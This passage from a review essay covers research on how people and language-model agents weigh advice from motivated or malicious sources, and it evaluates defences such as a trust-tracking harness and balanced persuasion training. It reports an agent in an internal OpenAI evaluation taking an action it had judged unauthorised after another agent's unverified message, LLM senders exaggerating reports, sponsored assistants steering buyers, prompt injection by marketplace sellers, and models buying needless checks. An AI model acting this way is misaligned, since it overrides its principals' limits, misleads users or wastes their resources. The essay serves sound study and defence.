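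In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), the same researchers found further evidence for both causes, and also found that people discounted biased advice better when they saw it next to unbiased advice. But in *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps* (2013), Ismayilov and Potters found that disclosure had no significant effect on advisers or listeners. And in *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict at all. Many avoided one because they would have to disclose it, which improved their advice. Disclosure therefore seems most likely to backfire when advisers can't avoid the conflict and listeners have nothing to compare the advice with.

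### Doubting useful information

People can also give too little weight to information from others. In a typical advice experiment, participants make an estimate, see someone else's, and move only 20 to 30% of the way towards it. Psychologists call this *egocentric discounting*. *Social information use and social information waste*, a review of this research, concludes that adults use social information inefficiently, although it is reliable and easy to get.

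People may underuse information from others because they are guarding against deception. Watson and Morgan tested this explanation in *Can epistemic vigilance explain the underuse of social information?*. Two players looked at images of blue and yellow circles and estimated, within two seconds, how many more there were of one colour than the other. The first player had easy images, and the second had hard images with the same answers. After making a first guess, the second player saw either advice from the first player or the first player's actual answer, which the researchers called spying. In the cooperative version, both players earned a reward if either was right. In the competitive version, only the player with more correct answers earned a reward.

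Competition made advice less honest, and it also made people rely less on the other player's information. At least some of their extra doubt was therefore justified. But the comparison combines advice with spied answers, which the other player had no chance to distort, so it can't show whether people doubted more than they should have.

Overall, fear of deception explains little of the underuse of advice. Wu and colleagues, who later adapted the task for language models, report that people moved 34% of the way towards advice and 37% of the way towards spied answers. If that fear were the main cause, people should have followed the spied answers much more closely, especially since the first player had the easier images.

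When the second players could choose between asking for advice and spying, most chose to spy. Yet in that version of the experiment, advice had more influence than answers obtained by spying, whatever the payoffs. Watson and Morgan had not expected this. It may be a selection effect, if the people who asked for advice were more trusting than those who spied.

*Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, a thesis chapter, defends the habit of discounting advice. Participants would earn more in these experiments if they took more advice, but too much trust can do serious harm outside the laboratory. A rule of thumb that is too cautious for an honest laboratory partner may suit a world where some people are dishonest.

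### Why the results differ

The credit card study made the sender's motive easy to take into account. Participants judged the same recommendation with four different bonuses, so they could easily see what was changing and only had to recognise that a larger bonus made the advice weaker evidence. Side-by-side comparison also helped the listeners in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*. In the rectangle and 20-period games, receivers also had to work out what a sender with that motive would do at each point. Receivers who are told the motive no longer have to recognise that the sender has a reason to mislead, but they still have to work out how the sender will act on it.

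Payment is a less convincing explanation. The credit card participants received a flat fee for hypothetical choices, whereas receivers in the cheap-talk, silence and 20-period games earned more for accuracy. The rectangle participants also received a flat fee, yet they trusted too much, which counts against the idea that the credit card participants merely described themselves as more vigilant than they were. Pantazi et al. found that high personal stakes may make people less likely to believe statements labelled as false. If so, paying for accuracy should have made receivers less gullible. No study here varied only the payment, so it remains unclear whether payment explains the difference.

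The evidence that feedback matters is stronger. Receivers in Nottingham never learned what silent senders had hidden, and their guesses fell only slightly over 30 rounds. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) likewise found too little scepticism when receivers had no repeated feedback. In Paris, receivers became much more cautious after being deceived once. But feedback has to reveal the sender's method as well as the error. The people who saw the true rectangles learned that their own were too small, but not how the provider had chosen the clues.

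Too much trust and too much doubt may also both come from people staying too close to where they started. Receivers in the cheap-talk, silence and 20-period games had no estimate of their own, so they started from the sender's message or its absence and corrected too little. Watson and Morgan's players started from a guess they had already made and moved too little from it. This would explain how the same person could believe a biased seller and ignore an honest colleague. The coin-jar estimators complicate this account, because they had seen the jar themselves and inflated advice still raised their estimates.

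## Experiments with language models that read motivated claims

Researchers have adapted some of the experiments with people, including the circle-counting game and the credit card study, for language models. They can also examine the internal workings of some models.

### Advice and spied answers

Wu and colleagues had LLMs play Watson and Morgan's game, in which the second player guesses about coloured circles and can revise that guess after seeing either the first player's advice or an answer spied from the first player. Copies of the same LLM, either GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, played both roles. A time limit wouldn't make an LLM unsure of its answer, so the researchers cluttered the pictures with other shapes instead.

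Like people, both LLMs moved further towards spied answers than towards advice, and further when the players shared the reward than when they competed for it. The instructions made this fairly easy, though, by stating outright that advice didn't have to be honest and that spying always revealed the first player's real guess.

When the researchers asked the LLMs to write out their reasoning before revising their guesses, the LLMs moved further towards the other player's number. In three of four cases they moved more than 60% of the distance, compared with 34 to 37% for people. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that reasoning can make an LLM too trusting. But the extra movement may have been sensible, because the LLMs' first guesses were right only 16 to 43% of the time and the other player had seen an easier picture.

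### Sixteen advisers in one conversation

Wu and colleagues also gave ten LLMs the scenarios about credit cards, houses and prescriptions from Oktar and colleagues' study. Each LLM judged all 16 combinations of adviser and incentive in one conversation, and rated the advisers and the incentives in separate conversations. As in the human study, the researchers used these ratings to calculate the rational model's predictions.

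| LLM | Correlation with the rational model | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| Three small models | 0.29 to 0.61 | 0.27 to 0.70 |

The reasoning models, which companies train to think at length before answering, did worse than the other large models. Much of DeepSeek-R1's low score came from the role in which a user described a conversation and asked for its opinion. Its correlation was −0.14 in that role, but 0.79 when it received the advice itself in the same conversation. The figures for the reasoning models are less certain because the researchers sampled those models only 10 times per condition, compared with 40 for most of the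 others.

The correlation with the rational model measures whether an LLM's opinion of the card is consistent with what it said about the adviser. An LLM that rated strangers as more caring than close friends could score well by trusting strangers more. As in the human study, the correlation doesn't measure accuracy or show whether the LLM trusted the advisers too much overall.

### Real sponsorships

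For a more realistic test, Wu and colleagues took 300 random sponsor messages from YouTube videos and replaced the brand names with generic descriptions. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3-70B read each message with the video's title and the channel's description, then rated the product's quality, the value of the deal to the channel and how much the channel cared about its viewers. Each LLM did this in two roles, with and without written reasoning, which gave 12 correlations with the rational model. These ranged from −0.01 to 0.19 and averaged 0.06.

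The researchers then added a sentence asking the LLM to consider why the channel was recommending the product, "specifically paying attention to their intentions and incentives". The average correlation rose to 0.18, and Wu and colleagues report a significant improvement in eight of the 12 cases. The best result was GPT-4o's rise from −0.01 to 0.31. Even at 0.31, the rational model accounts for only about 10% of the variation in the ratings.

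The wording of the added sentence made a difference. These are GPT-4o's average correlations across its four set-ups:

| Added sentence | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| None | 0.04 |
| Asks what the speaker is trying to achieve | 0.06 |
| Asks whether the recommendation might be biased | 0.12 |
| Asks about intentions and incentives | 0.21 |

The most effective sentence names the two quantities the rational model uses, so it may have worked partly because it revealed to the LLM what the test was about. The researchers didn't check whether the sentence also made the ratings more accurate.

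Wu and colleagues suspect irrelevant detail distracted the LLMs, because the rational model fitted short transcripts better than long ones. In one set-up with the added sentence, GPT-4o's correlation was 0.39 for the shortest quarter of transcripts and zero for the longest. But six of the 24 correlations in this comparison are zero to at least 14 decimal places. A fit that predicts the same rating for every video would produce such values, so the evidence about length is weak.

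The change in design could also explain part of the drop. The LLM rated all 16 credit card advisers in one conversation, where it could compare them, but saw each sponsorship in a separate conversation. Being able to compare also helps people. The products also differed in ways unrelated to the speaker's motive. Because the rational model includes only trust and incentives, an LLM that judged the products well from their descriptions could still have had a low correlation with it. The low correlations therefore show that the speaker's motive had little consistent influence on the ratings, but not that the LLMs overrated the products.

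Newer generations have replaced all the LLMs in these three experiments, so the figures don't describe current models. The LLMs also had to give only a number, whereas *Under the Influence* (2026) tests agents that receive advice while carrying out a task.

A later paper, *Beyond Skepticism* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026), tests whether LLMs can judge the intentions of language tutors. It reports that a prompt about the tutor's aims and incentives raised the correlation with a rational model to 0.94 in structured scenarios and to between 0.29 and 0.35 on real teaching material. But its 30 baseline correlations for structured scenarios match those of Wu and colleagues to the third decimal, even though the task is supposed to be different. The baselines therefore can't count as new evidence, and it's unclear how much the prompt improved on them.

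### Spotting a problem without acting on it

A receiver can misjudge how reliable a source is, or judge it correctly and then fail to use that judgement. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) credits a recent benchmark, Learn2Discern, with separating these two failures.

*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) found a clear case of the second failure in over a million trials with six LLMs. The LLMs reliably detected fabricated statistics, such as an impossibly small margin of error, when they examined a source on its own, but treated them as valid when they had to combine several sources that disagreed. They endorsed the source containing the fabricated statistics even when they had flagged the fabrication in their own written reasoning.

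LLMs can weigh evidence reasonably well in other settings. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a game based on historical trials at London's Old Bailey, in which a prosecutor presents evidence over three rounds to an LLM acting as the court. The beliefs of the larger LLMs, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, responded to the strength of the evidence and correlated moderately with estimates from Bayes' rule. Smaller LLMs did worse. But the court eventually saw all the evidence, so the LLMs never had to consider what a prosecutor who wants a conviction might leave out.

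### Motives that models rarely suggest

In the credit card scenarios, the researchers told the LLM what the adviser stood to gain, but receivers often have to work out the motive themselves. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, studied how readily LLMs do this. (This is a different Wu from the one who led the YouTube experiment.) In their scenario, a doctor learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for treatment that never took place. The doctor either stays silent or reports the colleague to the clinic, the authorities or a newspaper.

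Five LLMs largely agreed with 867 people about which of these choices showed good character, but disagreed with them about the motives behind the choices. On a six-point scale, the LLMs rated concern for others 1.13 points higher on average than people did, the wish to harm or embarrass the colleague 1.07 points lower, and self-interest 0.91 points lower.

Newer LLMs show a similar pattern. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, gave the scenario to four Claude models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. When the doctor reported the fraud, all four rated concern for others 0.59 to 1.59 points higher than people did, and the wish to harm 0.08 to 1.71 points lower.

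An LLM could give a low rating for malice because it doesn't suspect any, or because its training discourages it from saying so. To find out which, Wu and Shi examined Gemma 4 12B, an open model whose internal activity they could read. They trained a *linear probe*, a simple formula that estimates a property from this activity, for each motive. The training texts described 70 everyday events, each in four versions that differed only in the stated motive. The researchers then compared the probe's reading with the LLM's rating, on a scale where 1 is the level for texts that state the motive and 0 the level for texts that state an opposing one. When the doctor reported the fraud to the clinic, the results were:

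| Motive | Internal reading | LLM's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Wish to harm | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 |
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 |
| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 |

The probe readings and the LLM's own ratings don't differ significantly for the two selfish or hostile motives, so the LLM doesn't seem to have been hiding a suspicion. It reported much more of the two virtuous motives than the probes found. Asking such an LLM to be frank might therefore reduce its praise but wouldn't reveal a suspicion of malice.

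The LLM could still attribute malice when the story gave a reason to. Wu and Shi had it complete a sentence about why an employee in a similar story had acted as he did. It named a hostile motive in at most 1% of its answers, compared with 8.5 to 16.3% of people's answers. When the researchers added a sentence saying that the employee had a grudge, the LLM's rate rose to between 55 and 93%. When they instead added an irrelevant sentence about moving an armchair, the rate was 7% or less.

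This suggests that LLMs acting as receivers may use a motive they read about but seldom suspect one unprompted, which matters because a deceptive seller is unlikely to mention its own motive. But the evidence is indirect, because the LLMs judged a character in a story and didn't have to decide whether to believe a claim. The human answers also don't establish the character's true motive, so people may have been too suspicious. The probes could have missed information that the LLM stores in another form, and Wu and Shi probed only one fairly small model.

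### Predicting an opponent

Researchers have also tested LLMs in *inspection games*, which resemble the audit game. Shrestha, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Infer Human Actions and Motives?*, found that in a separate prediction game, leading LLMs predicted players' actions almost as accurately as people did, but didn't improve over repeated rounds. In the inspection game, the LLMs, unlike people, failed to recognise a player's motive and use it to predict that player's behaviour in a new context.

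*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found better results in a game against a computer opponent. In each of 150 rounds, the player was an employee who could work or shirk, while the opponent decided whether to inspect. The opponent anticipated how the player would react to its choices. Some LLMs only chose a move, while others had to predict the opponent's move first.

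| LLM | Average payoff, simple prompt | Average payoff, predicting first |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | not tested |

GPT-5 and the prompted GPT-4.1 did about as well as people, and the others did worse. In a version of rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 also outperformed people and adapted to opponents that reasoned at different depths.

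All three models earned much more with the prediction prompt, but only GPT-4.1 predicted its opponent better than chance. DeepSeek did no better than chance and Gemini did worse, so good predictions don't explain the whole gain. Part of the benefit may have come from being less repetitive, since Sohail and colleagues found that groups that changed their choices more often tended to earn more.

These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Shrestha and colleagues. A player can win an inspection game by adapting to the opponent's recent moves, but predicting the opponent's behaviour in a new situation requires understanding what the opponent wants. A receiver that can only adapt to recent moves could track a seller's record well and still be misled when the seller's incentives change.

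### Language models as senders

A receiver's task also depends on how senders behave. Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested eight LLMs as senders in Crawford and Sobel's game and collected 39,569 messages. Each LLM saw the state, its own bias and both sides' payoffs, then wrote one short message to the receiver.

When the bias was zero, the LLMs reported the state exactly. When it was 0.01, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of the state plus the bias. The LLMs also added larger biases to their reports. Whether the prompt told them to be honest or to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference. On a scale from 0 (messages carry no information) to 1 (messages fully identify the state), the messages scored 0.82 at a bias of 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the most informative equilibrium.

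A receiver that knows the sender's bias can see through this exaggeration, but it is still dishonest, and a naive receiver would take exactly the action the sender wants. The exaggeration gained nothing in this benchmark because the receiver was a statistical procedure that was fitted to each LLM's messages and learned to remove the bias.

Some of the LLMs could also describe the strategic alternative. When Hasani Balyani and colleagues told them how many intervals the equilibrium has, Gemini 3.5 Flash stated a correct interval in 84 to 99% of its messages, and GPT-5.5 in 65 to 80%. Two other reasoning models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3, did so in 20 to 64%. The four models without reasoning almost never did.

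To test whether the reasoning models derived the intervals or just followed the hint, the researchers also gave them a false hint with an impossibly high number of intervals. Gemini 3.5 Flash still stated an interval from the true equilibrium in 9 to 35% of its messages, while the other models did so in 2% or less. GPT-5.5 mostly used the false number and wrote labels such as "Interval 9". Even Gemini may have reproduced the formula from its training data instead of deriving it, since it is a standard result.

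None of the LLMs used the equilibrium intervals without the hint, but they had no reason to, because a sender facing this receiver loses less by adding its bias. The experiment therefore can't show whether LLMs would stay transparent if being vague gave them a better result.

A receiver that relies on this transparency could do badly if the sender changes its behaviour. Suppose it always subtracts 0.12 from the report, or from the midpoint if the sender states an interval. Ignoring reports that would exceed 1, its mean squared loss compares with that of a naive receiver as follows:

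| What the sender does | Loss if the receiver subtracts 0.12 | Loss if the receiver believes the report |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a bias of 0.12 | 0 | 0.014 |
| Has no bias and reports the state | 0.014 | 0 |
| Expects the correction and adds 0.24 | 0.014 | 0.058 |
| States one of the two equilibrium intervals | 0.050 | 0.035 |

Subtracting 0.12 is worse than believing the report whenever the sender adds less than 0.06. The receiver therefore needs to know the sender's current bias and whether the sender still reports the same way. Occasional audits could help with both. As long as the sender adds a constant amount, every audited report will be too high by that amount, so a different gap would mean that something has changed.

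Sales talk is harder to correct because it often contains no number to adjust. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), LLMs instructed to persuade customers used superlatives and emotional language 96 percentage points more often for sponsored books than for others. They also added warnings and caveats to the alternatives. False claims were only 3 points more common for sponsored books, so a buyer that checked only for false statements would miss most of the bias.

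A buyer can sometimes get better information by asking for it in a different form. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, tested LLM assistants whose instructions hinted at a sponsorship. Ten open models recommended a sponsored flight that cost roughly twice as much as the alternative in 46.9% of cases. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, this fell to 1.0%. For two OpenAI models, it fell from 53.0% to zero. The user didn't have to estimate the assistant's bias. But the assistant still produced the table, and an assistant with firmer instructions to sell might omit or falsify important figures.

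## AI agents given bad advice during a task, and the defences tested

Most of the language models in the last section only had to rate a claim or make a prediction. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues tested models that had to act while another model advised them.

The experiments used three kinds of task. In four web navigation tasks, the agent followed links between real websites to find a safe download of a video game while avoiding pages with a virus. In ten shopping tasks, it chose among four real listings for the same kind of item, one of which was a scam. In ten code-merging tasks, it chose one of four proposed changes to a program. Only one change helped fix a security flaw, while the others only appeared to fix it or introduced new flaws.

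Before each decision, the agent received a sentence or two of advice from GPT-5, which had access to the right answer. The agent was told only that the advice came from another player. A benevolent adviser argued for the best option, while a malicious one argued against it or for a worse one. One shopping task offered four Chevrolet Camaros, including a convertible at about half the price of two of the others. The malicious adviser praised the savings, and the benevolent one warned that the price was suspiciously low.

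### How far the advice moved the agents

All six models did much worse with bad advice than without an adviser. These are the average shares of tasks they solved, with the three kinds of task weighted equally:

| Model | No adviser | Bad advice | Good advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 74.4% | 46.7% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 73.3% | 25.0% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 71.7% | 28.3% | 100% |
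| Claude Opus 4.8 | 71.7% | 30.0% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 68.9% | 23.3% | 88.3% |
| Grok 4.5 | 67.2% | 30.0% | 83.3% |

On average, bad advice lowered the success rate by 40.6 percentage points and good advice raised it by 19.9. In the shopping tasks, agents with a malicious adviser found the best deal only 21.7% of the time, less often than they would have by picking listings at random. Claude Opus 4.8 ignored some good advice and gained almost nothing from it, but still lost as much from bad advice as most of the other agents.

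The figures for single models are rough. Claude's drop from 75% to zero in web navigation, for example, is based on only four tasks, each worth 25 percentage points. Models that scored higher without an adviser weren't significantly better at resisting bad advice, but those scores varied so little between models that the study could easily have missed a connection.

The set-up also favoured the adviser. It was told which option to argue against, and it could tailor its arguments to each decision. The agents couldn't run the code or question a seller, and they were told to reply with a choice and no explanation. In real use, a manipulator may have less information and the agent may be able to check more.

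### Judging the action separately

Robinson and colleagues then asked the same models to estimate the value of following each recommendation, from −1 for an action that defeats the purpose of the task to 1 for the best possible action. The estimates averaged −0.47 for bad advice and +0.54 for good advice, and every model rated the good advice significantly higher. The models could therefore judge the recommendations fairly well, but often did not use that judgement when choosing. The LLMs in *Trust, but Don't Verify* similarly relied on statistics they had flagged as fabricated.

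The researchers blame naive trust in the adviser, but the adviser's arguments may also have changed how the models assessed the options. An agent persuaded that a cheap car is a bargain is still following its own judgement, which the argument has altered. Either explanation suggests having the model assess the action without being shown the argument for it.

### The vigilance harness

A harness is a program that controls what a model sees and turns its answers into actions. Robinson and colleagues' *vigilance harness* sends the model three separate queries before each decision. The first shows the model the advice and asks only which option the adviser recommends. The second asks for that option's value *v*, on the scale from −1 to 1, without showing the advice. The third asks what the model would do itself, and includes neither the advice nor the estimated value.

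The harness also keeps a running estimate λ of how far it can trust the adviser. It treats (1 + *v*)/2 as the chance that a benevolent adviser would make this recommendation, and (1 − *v*)/2 as the chance that a malicious one would. Bayes' rule then gives the probability *p* that the adviser is benevolent:

$$p = \frac{(1+v)\,\lambda}{(1+v)\,\lambda+(1-v)(1-\lambda)}.$$

Trust moves only part of the way towards *p*:

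$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \lambda + \alpha\,|v|\,(p-\lambda).$$

The step size α is 0.5 in the experiments, and the factor |*v*| makes the step smaller when the recommendation looks neither clearly good nor clearly bad. If the adviser's option differs from the model's own choice, the harness follows the adviser only if the updated trust is higher than τ, an estimate of how often the model solves this kind of task alone.

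Suppose τ is 0.7 and trust starts at 0.5. A recommendation valued at −0.5 gives a *p* of 0.25. Trust moves a quarter of the way there, to 0.44, and the agent makes its own choice. If the recommendation is instead valued at +0.5, *p* is 0.75, but trust rises only to 0.56, so the agent still rejects the advice. If the adviser keeps making +0.5 recommendations, trust rises to 0.62, 0.67 and then 0.72, so the agent starts following the adviser at the fourth good recommendation. Bayes' rule alone would have put trust at 0.75 after the first good recommendation.

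The harness updates trust before it decides whether to follow a recommendation, so the recommendation itself affects that decision. The published results fit this order. The shopping and code-merging tasks have only one decision each, and when the researchers set τ to 0.5, agents solved 55% of the code tasks with bad advice and 100% with good advice. If the decision had come before the update, trust would also have been 0.5 every time, and the agents would have treated good and bad advice alike, either always following it or always ignoring it. Neither rule can produce those two figures.

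When there is only one decision, the formulas simplify to

$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = 0.5 + 0.25\,v\,|v|,$$

so trust always ends up between 0.25 and 0.75. With a τ of 0.7, the agent follows the adviser only if it values the recommendation above 0.89. Good advice averaged 0.92 in code merging but only 0.65 in shopping. An agent that solves more than three quarters of such tasks alone will never change its choice, however good the advice looks.

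Over a longer series of recommendations, the harness has the opposite weakness. With the same settings, six recommendations in a row valued at +0.5 raise trust to 0.80. If the seventh is valued at −0.5, trust drops only to 0.74, and the agent follows advice it has just judged harmful. An adviser could therefore build trust and then exploit it, as the enemies in Sobel's game do. Robinson and colleagues didn't test this, because each of their advisers was either benevolent or malicious throughout.

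### What the protection costs

The researchers compared the harness with a simple prompt warning the agent that the recommendation "can either be helpful or manipulative" and telling it to follow only advice it believed to be correct. With bad advice, the harness raised success by 36.4 points and the warning by 18.1. With good advice, the harness lowered success by 17.2 points and the warning by 15.6.

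| Defence | Success with bad advice | Success with good advice | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.6% | 91.1% | 60.8% |
| Warning prompt | 48.6% | 75.6% | 62.1% |
| Vigilance harness | 66.9% | 73.9% | 70.4% |
| No adviser at all | 71.2% | 71.2% | 71.2% |

The last row shows that the harness also removes most of the benefit of good advice. Agents with no defence did 19.9 points better with good advice than alone, but those with the harness did only 2.7 points better. The harness protects agents mostly by making them behave as though nobody had advised them.

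On these averages, the harness beats having no defence once more than about 32% of advisers are malicious, while the warning prompt needs about 46%. Above 39%, an agent would do slightly better still by ignoring all advice. These thresholds are approximate because there were so few tasks.

Some loss of good advice is hard to avoid. An agent that already succeeds 70% of the time can gain at most 30 percentage points from advice but can lose 70, so it has good reason to be cautious. The success rate also doesn't reflect how serious each failure is. In the shopping tasks, missing the best deal counts the same as paying a scammer. If being scammed is much worse, it may be reasonable to give up some good advice to avoid it.

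But the agents also lost some good advice because of how the researchers set τ. In a task with one decision, a τ of 0.5 means that the agent follows any recommendation it values above zero. This setting gave better results overall than matching τ to each model's own success rate:

| | Code, bad advice | Code, good advice | Shopping, bad advice | Shopping, good advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ matched to the model's success rate | 63.3% | 83.3% | 66.7% | 71.7% |
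| τ of 0.5 | 55.0% | 100% | 58.3% | 93.3% |
| No adviser | 66.7% | 66.7% | 67.8% | 67.8% |

When half the advisers were malicious, agents with a τ of 0.5 solved 77.5% of the code tasks and 75.8% of the shopping tasks. This is clearly better than ignoring the adviser, so the models' estimates contain useful information that the stricter setting discards. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the harness works best when τ matches the model's real ability. Their results support this for web navigation, where success with a τ of 0.5 was only 45.8% with bad advice and 33.3% with good advice. The models valued even the right links there at 0.05 on average, probably because every page in that task looked dangerous.

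The harness therefore depends on the accuracy of the value estimates. In ten extra puzzles from Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes onto targets, the models were worse at recognising harmful moves, and the warning prompt protected better against bad advice than the harness did. The harness also used more output tokens than the warning, which makes an agent more expensive to run. But it records the estimated value behind each decision, so a person can see why the agent accepted or rejected the advice.

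### Training models when to change their minds

In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI, an agent reasoned that an action was unauthorised, then took it after accepting another agent's unverified message as authorisation. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company is building training exercises that teach its models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

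Training can also make a model distrust correct information. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) compared models trained only to resist persuasion, only to accept it, or to do either as appropriate. To create training data, they had two small language models discuss trivia questions and produce several possible replies at each turn. They scored each reply by the number of correct answers in it and the rest of the conversation, then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring replies. For the balanced model, they used equal numbers of examples where it should resist and where it should give way.

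The test used new trivia conversations. In half, the other speaker challenged a correct answer, and in the other half, the speaker corrected a wrong one. For Llama-3.1-70B, the results were:

| Training | Kept a correct answer | Accepted a correction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| Accept only | 41.7% | 66.2% |
| Resist only | 50.7% | 13.7% |
| Balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% |

The model trained only to resist accepted fewer than one in seven corrections. It didn't even get better at defending correct answers, possibly because some training runs produced a model that refused to answer any questions. But a developer who measured only resistance to misinformation would have wrongly chosen this model, because it did best of the four in a separate test that contained only false claims. It adopted 15.1% of them, compared with 22.7% for the balanced model and 60.8% for the untrained one.

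Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also challenged the models by simply saying they didn't think an answer was right and asking whether the model was sure. The untrained model's accuracy fell from 73.1% to 40.1%, while the balanced model's stayed at about 73%.

Balanced training also helped when models discussed questions in pairs. When Llama-3.1-70B without this training was paired with a weaker 8B model, the order in which they spoke could determine whether the stronger model improved the weaker one's answers or adopted its mistakes. After the 70B model received balanced training, the order mattered much less, and the pair's average accuracy rose from 71.7% to 74.2%.

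To find out how the balanced training worked, the researchers examined a smaller Llama model. They could predict with about 96% accuracy whether it would change its answer, using the probabilities it gave to its own answer and the alternative. Neither speaker's apparent confidence made a significant difference. The model had learned to pick the more plausible answer, which works for trivia because plausible answers are more often correct. It hadn't learned to consider why someone would want it to change its mind, so a seller's plausible but false claim that an unfamiliar phone is waterproof would probably still succeed.

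A receiver that can't judge an answer directly may be able to rely on the speaker's track record, but models don't do this reliably. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) reports that LLMs working with other models paid too little attention to their partners' past performance and too much to superficial cues in the current conversation. The LLMs also followed partners who contradicted what the LLMs already knew. The paper proposes estimating each partner's reliability separately from combining the answers, and rewarding the model during training for identifying reliable partners. The vigilance harness makes a similar separation without training.

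### Paying for checks that change nothing

An agent can also take more precautions than a task warrants. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) gave seven LLMs 324 scenarios in which they worked with an imperfect partner. Each scenario required three decisions, such as whether to rely on the partner, check its work, help it or take over. The instructions stated all the rules and costs, so the researchers could calculate the lowest-cost choice for each decision. GPT-5.6 Sol made all three lowest-cost choices in 96.9% of scenarios, while the other models did so in 56.5 to 81.5%.

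A check is worth paying for only if its result could change what the agent does next and that change would save more than the check costs. In one scenario about a team working on an archive, six of the seven models paid 0.30 to test a junior colleague, although the result would reduce the team's expected losses by only 0.046.

In 32 scenarios where the best choice was to skip the test, Gemini 3.8 Flash bought it 26 times and Claude Sonnet 5 bought it 29 times. The models bought 108 unnecessary tests in total, 61 of which would have been useless even if free, because no result could have led to a better decision. The models also sometimes skipped a test worth buying.

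Several models reacted to evidence in the right direction but too strongly. In one scenario, the cheapest choice was to keep the basic contract after a partner succeeded and to switch to one that paid for performance after a partner failed. Gemini and Sonnet switched to the performance contract after a success and bought a full guarantee after a failure. When Chu and Huang gave the models the correct probabilities for some of the scenarios, the models avoided some errors but made new ones, so better beliefs alone didn't ensure better decisions.

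These models bought too much protection, whereas the agents in Robinson and colleagues' study trusted too much. Differences between the models can't fully explain this, because Qwen3.8-27B took part in both studies and made both mistakes. Chu and Huang may also have encouraged caution by telling the models that the partner could fail and listing the tests among the available actions. The agents in the earlier study received a persuasive argument and had no test to buy. A model's caution in one setting is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave in the other.

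### AI buyers and manipulative sellers

Market experiments add competing sellers and actual purchases. In *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), AI agents found restaurants and building contractors for customers and ordered from AI agents representing the businesses. Some businesses had manipulative descriptions, with fake awards, invented reviews or warnings that rivals' food was unsafe. Others used *prompt injection*, text disguised as an instruction to the AI model reading it.

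The stronger models, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, mostly resisted manipulation. The manipulative business typically received an average of less than one of three possible payments from them. Sonnet was almost unaffected by any tactic, but Gemini's average rose to 1.6 under the most aggressive prompt injection in the restaurant market. GPT-4o and two small open models were much more vulnerable, and prompt injection often diverted all of their payments to the manipulative business.

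These results look better than those of Robinson and colleagues, even though the models are older. One likely reason is that the manipulative businesses used crude, fixed descriptions with blatant claims about awards or food poisoning, while GPT-5 had the right answer and wrote a specific argument for each decision. Agents that resist obvious tricks may still be misled by a well-informed adviser.

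The buyers also had a weakness that sellers could exploit without lying. Every model strongly favoured the first offer it received, accepting it 60 to 100% of the time, and almost never chose the third. Bansal and colleagues point out that a business could therefore gain more by replying faster than by improving its product. Scepticism about descriptions helps buyers little if they pay before comparing the offers. Sellers can plan around such habits when they are regular. Buecheler and colleagues describe an earlier test, ABxLab, in which changes to prices, ratings, product order and persuasive text shifted the choices of several AI shoppers by large, predictable amounts.

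A marketplace can also protect buyers by making lies expensive for sellers. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market in which GPT-4o played all the buyers and sellers. Sellers chose whether to make a high- or low-quality product and how to advertise it. Buyers saw the advertised quality and the seller's past ratings, but learned the true quality only after buying. In one version, sellers could attach a *warrant*, a deposit they would lose if a buyer successfully challenged the claim.

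Without a warrant, sellers in the market earned more per sale by lying. A seller earned $4 from an honestly advertised high-quality product and $6 from a low-quality one advertised as high-quality, while the deceived buyer lost $4. A seller who warranted a high-quality claim staked $8 on it, and a buyer paid $1 to challenge it. If a buyer challenged a false warranted claim, the seller's $6 profit became a $2 loss, and the buyer gained $3 overall. Lying under a warrant therefore earns less per product sold than honestly selling high quality if buyers challenge more than a quarter of false claims.

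The warrant also avoids the commitment problem in the audit game, where a receiver loses its reason to check once senders become honest. With a warrant, the buyer already knows the true quality when it decides whether to challenge, so it pays for a challenge only when it expects to win and can deter dishonest sellers without continuing to check honest ones.

| Average per run | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
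|---|---|---|
| Fake high-quality products sold | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| All products sold | 357 | 462 |
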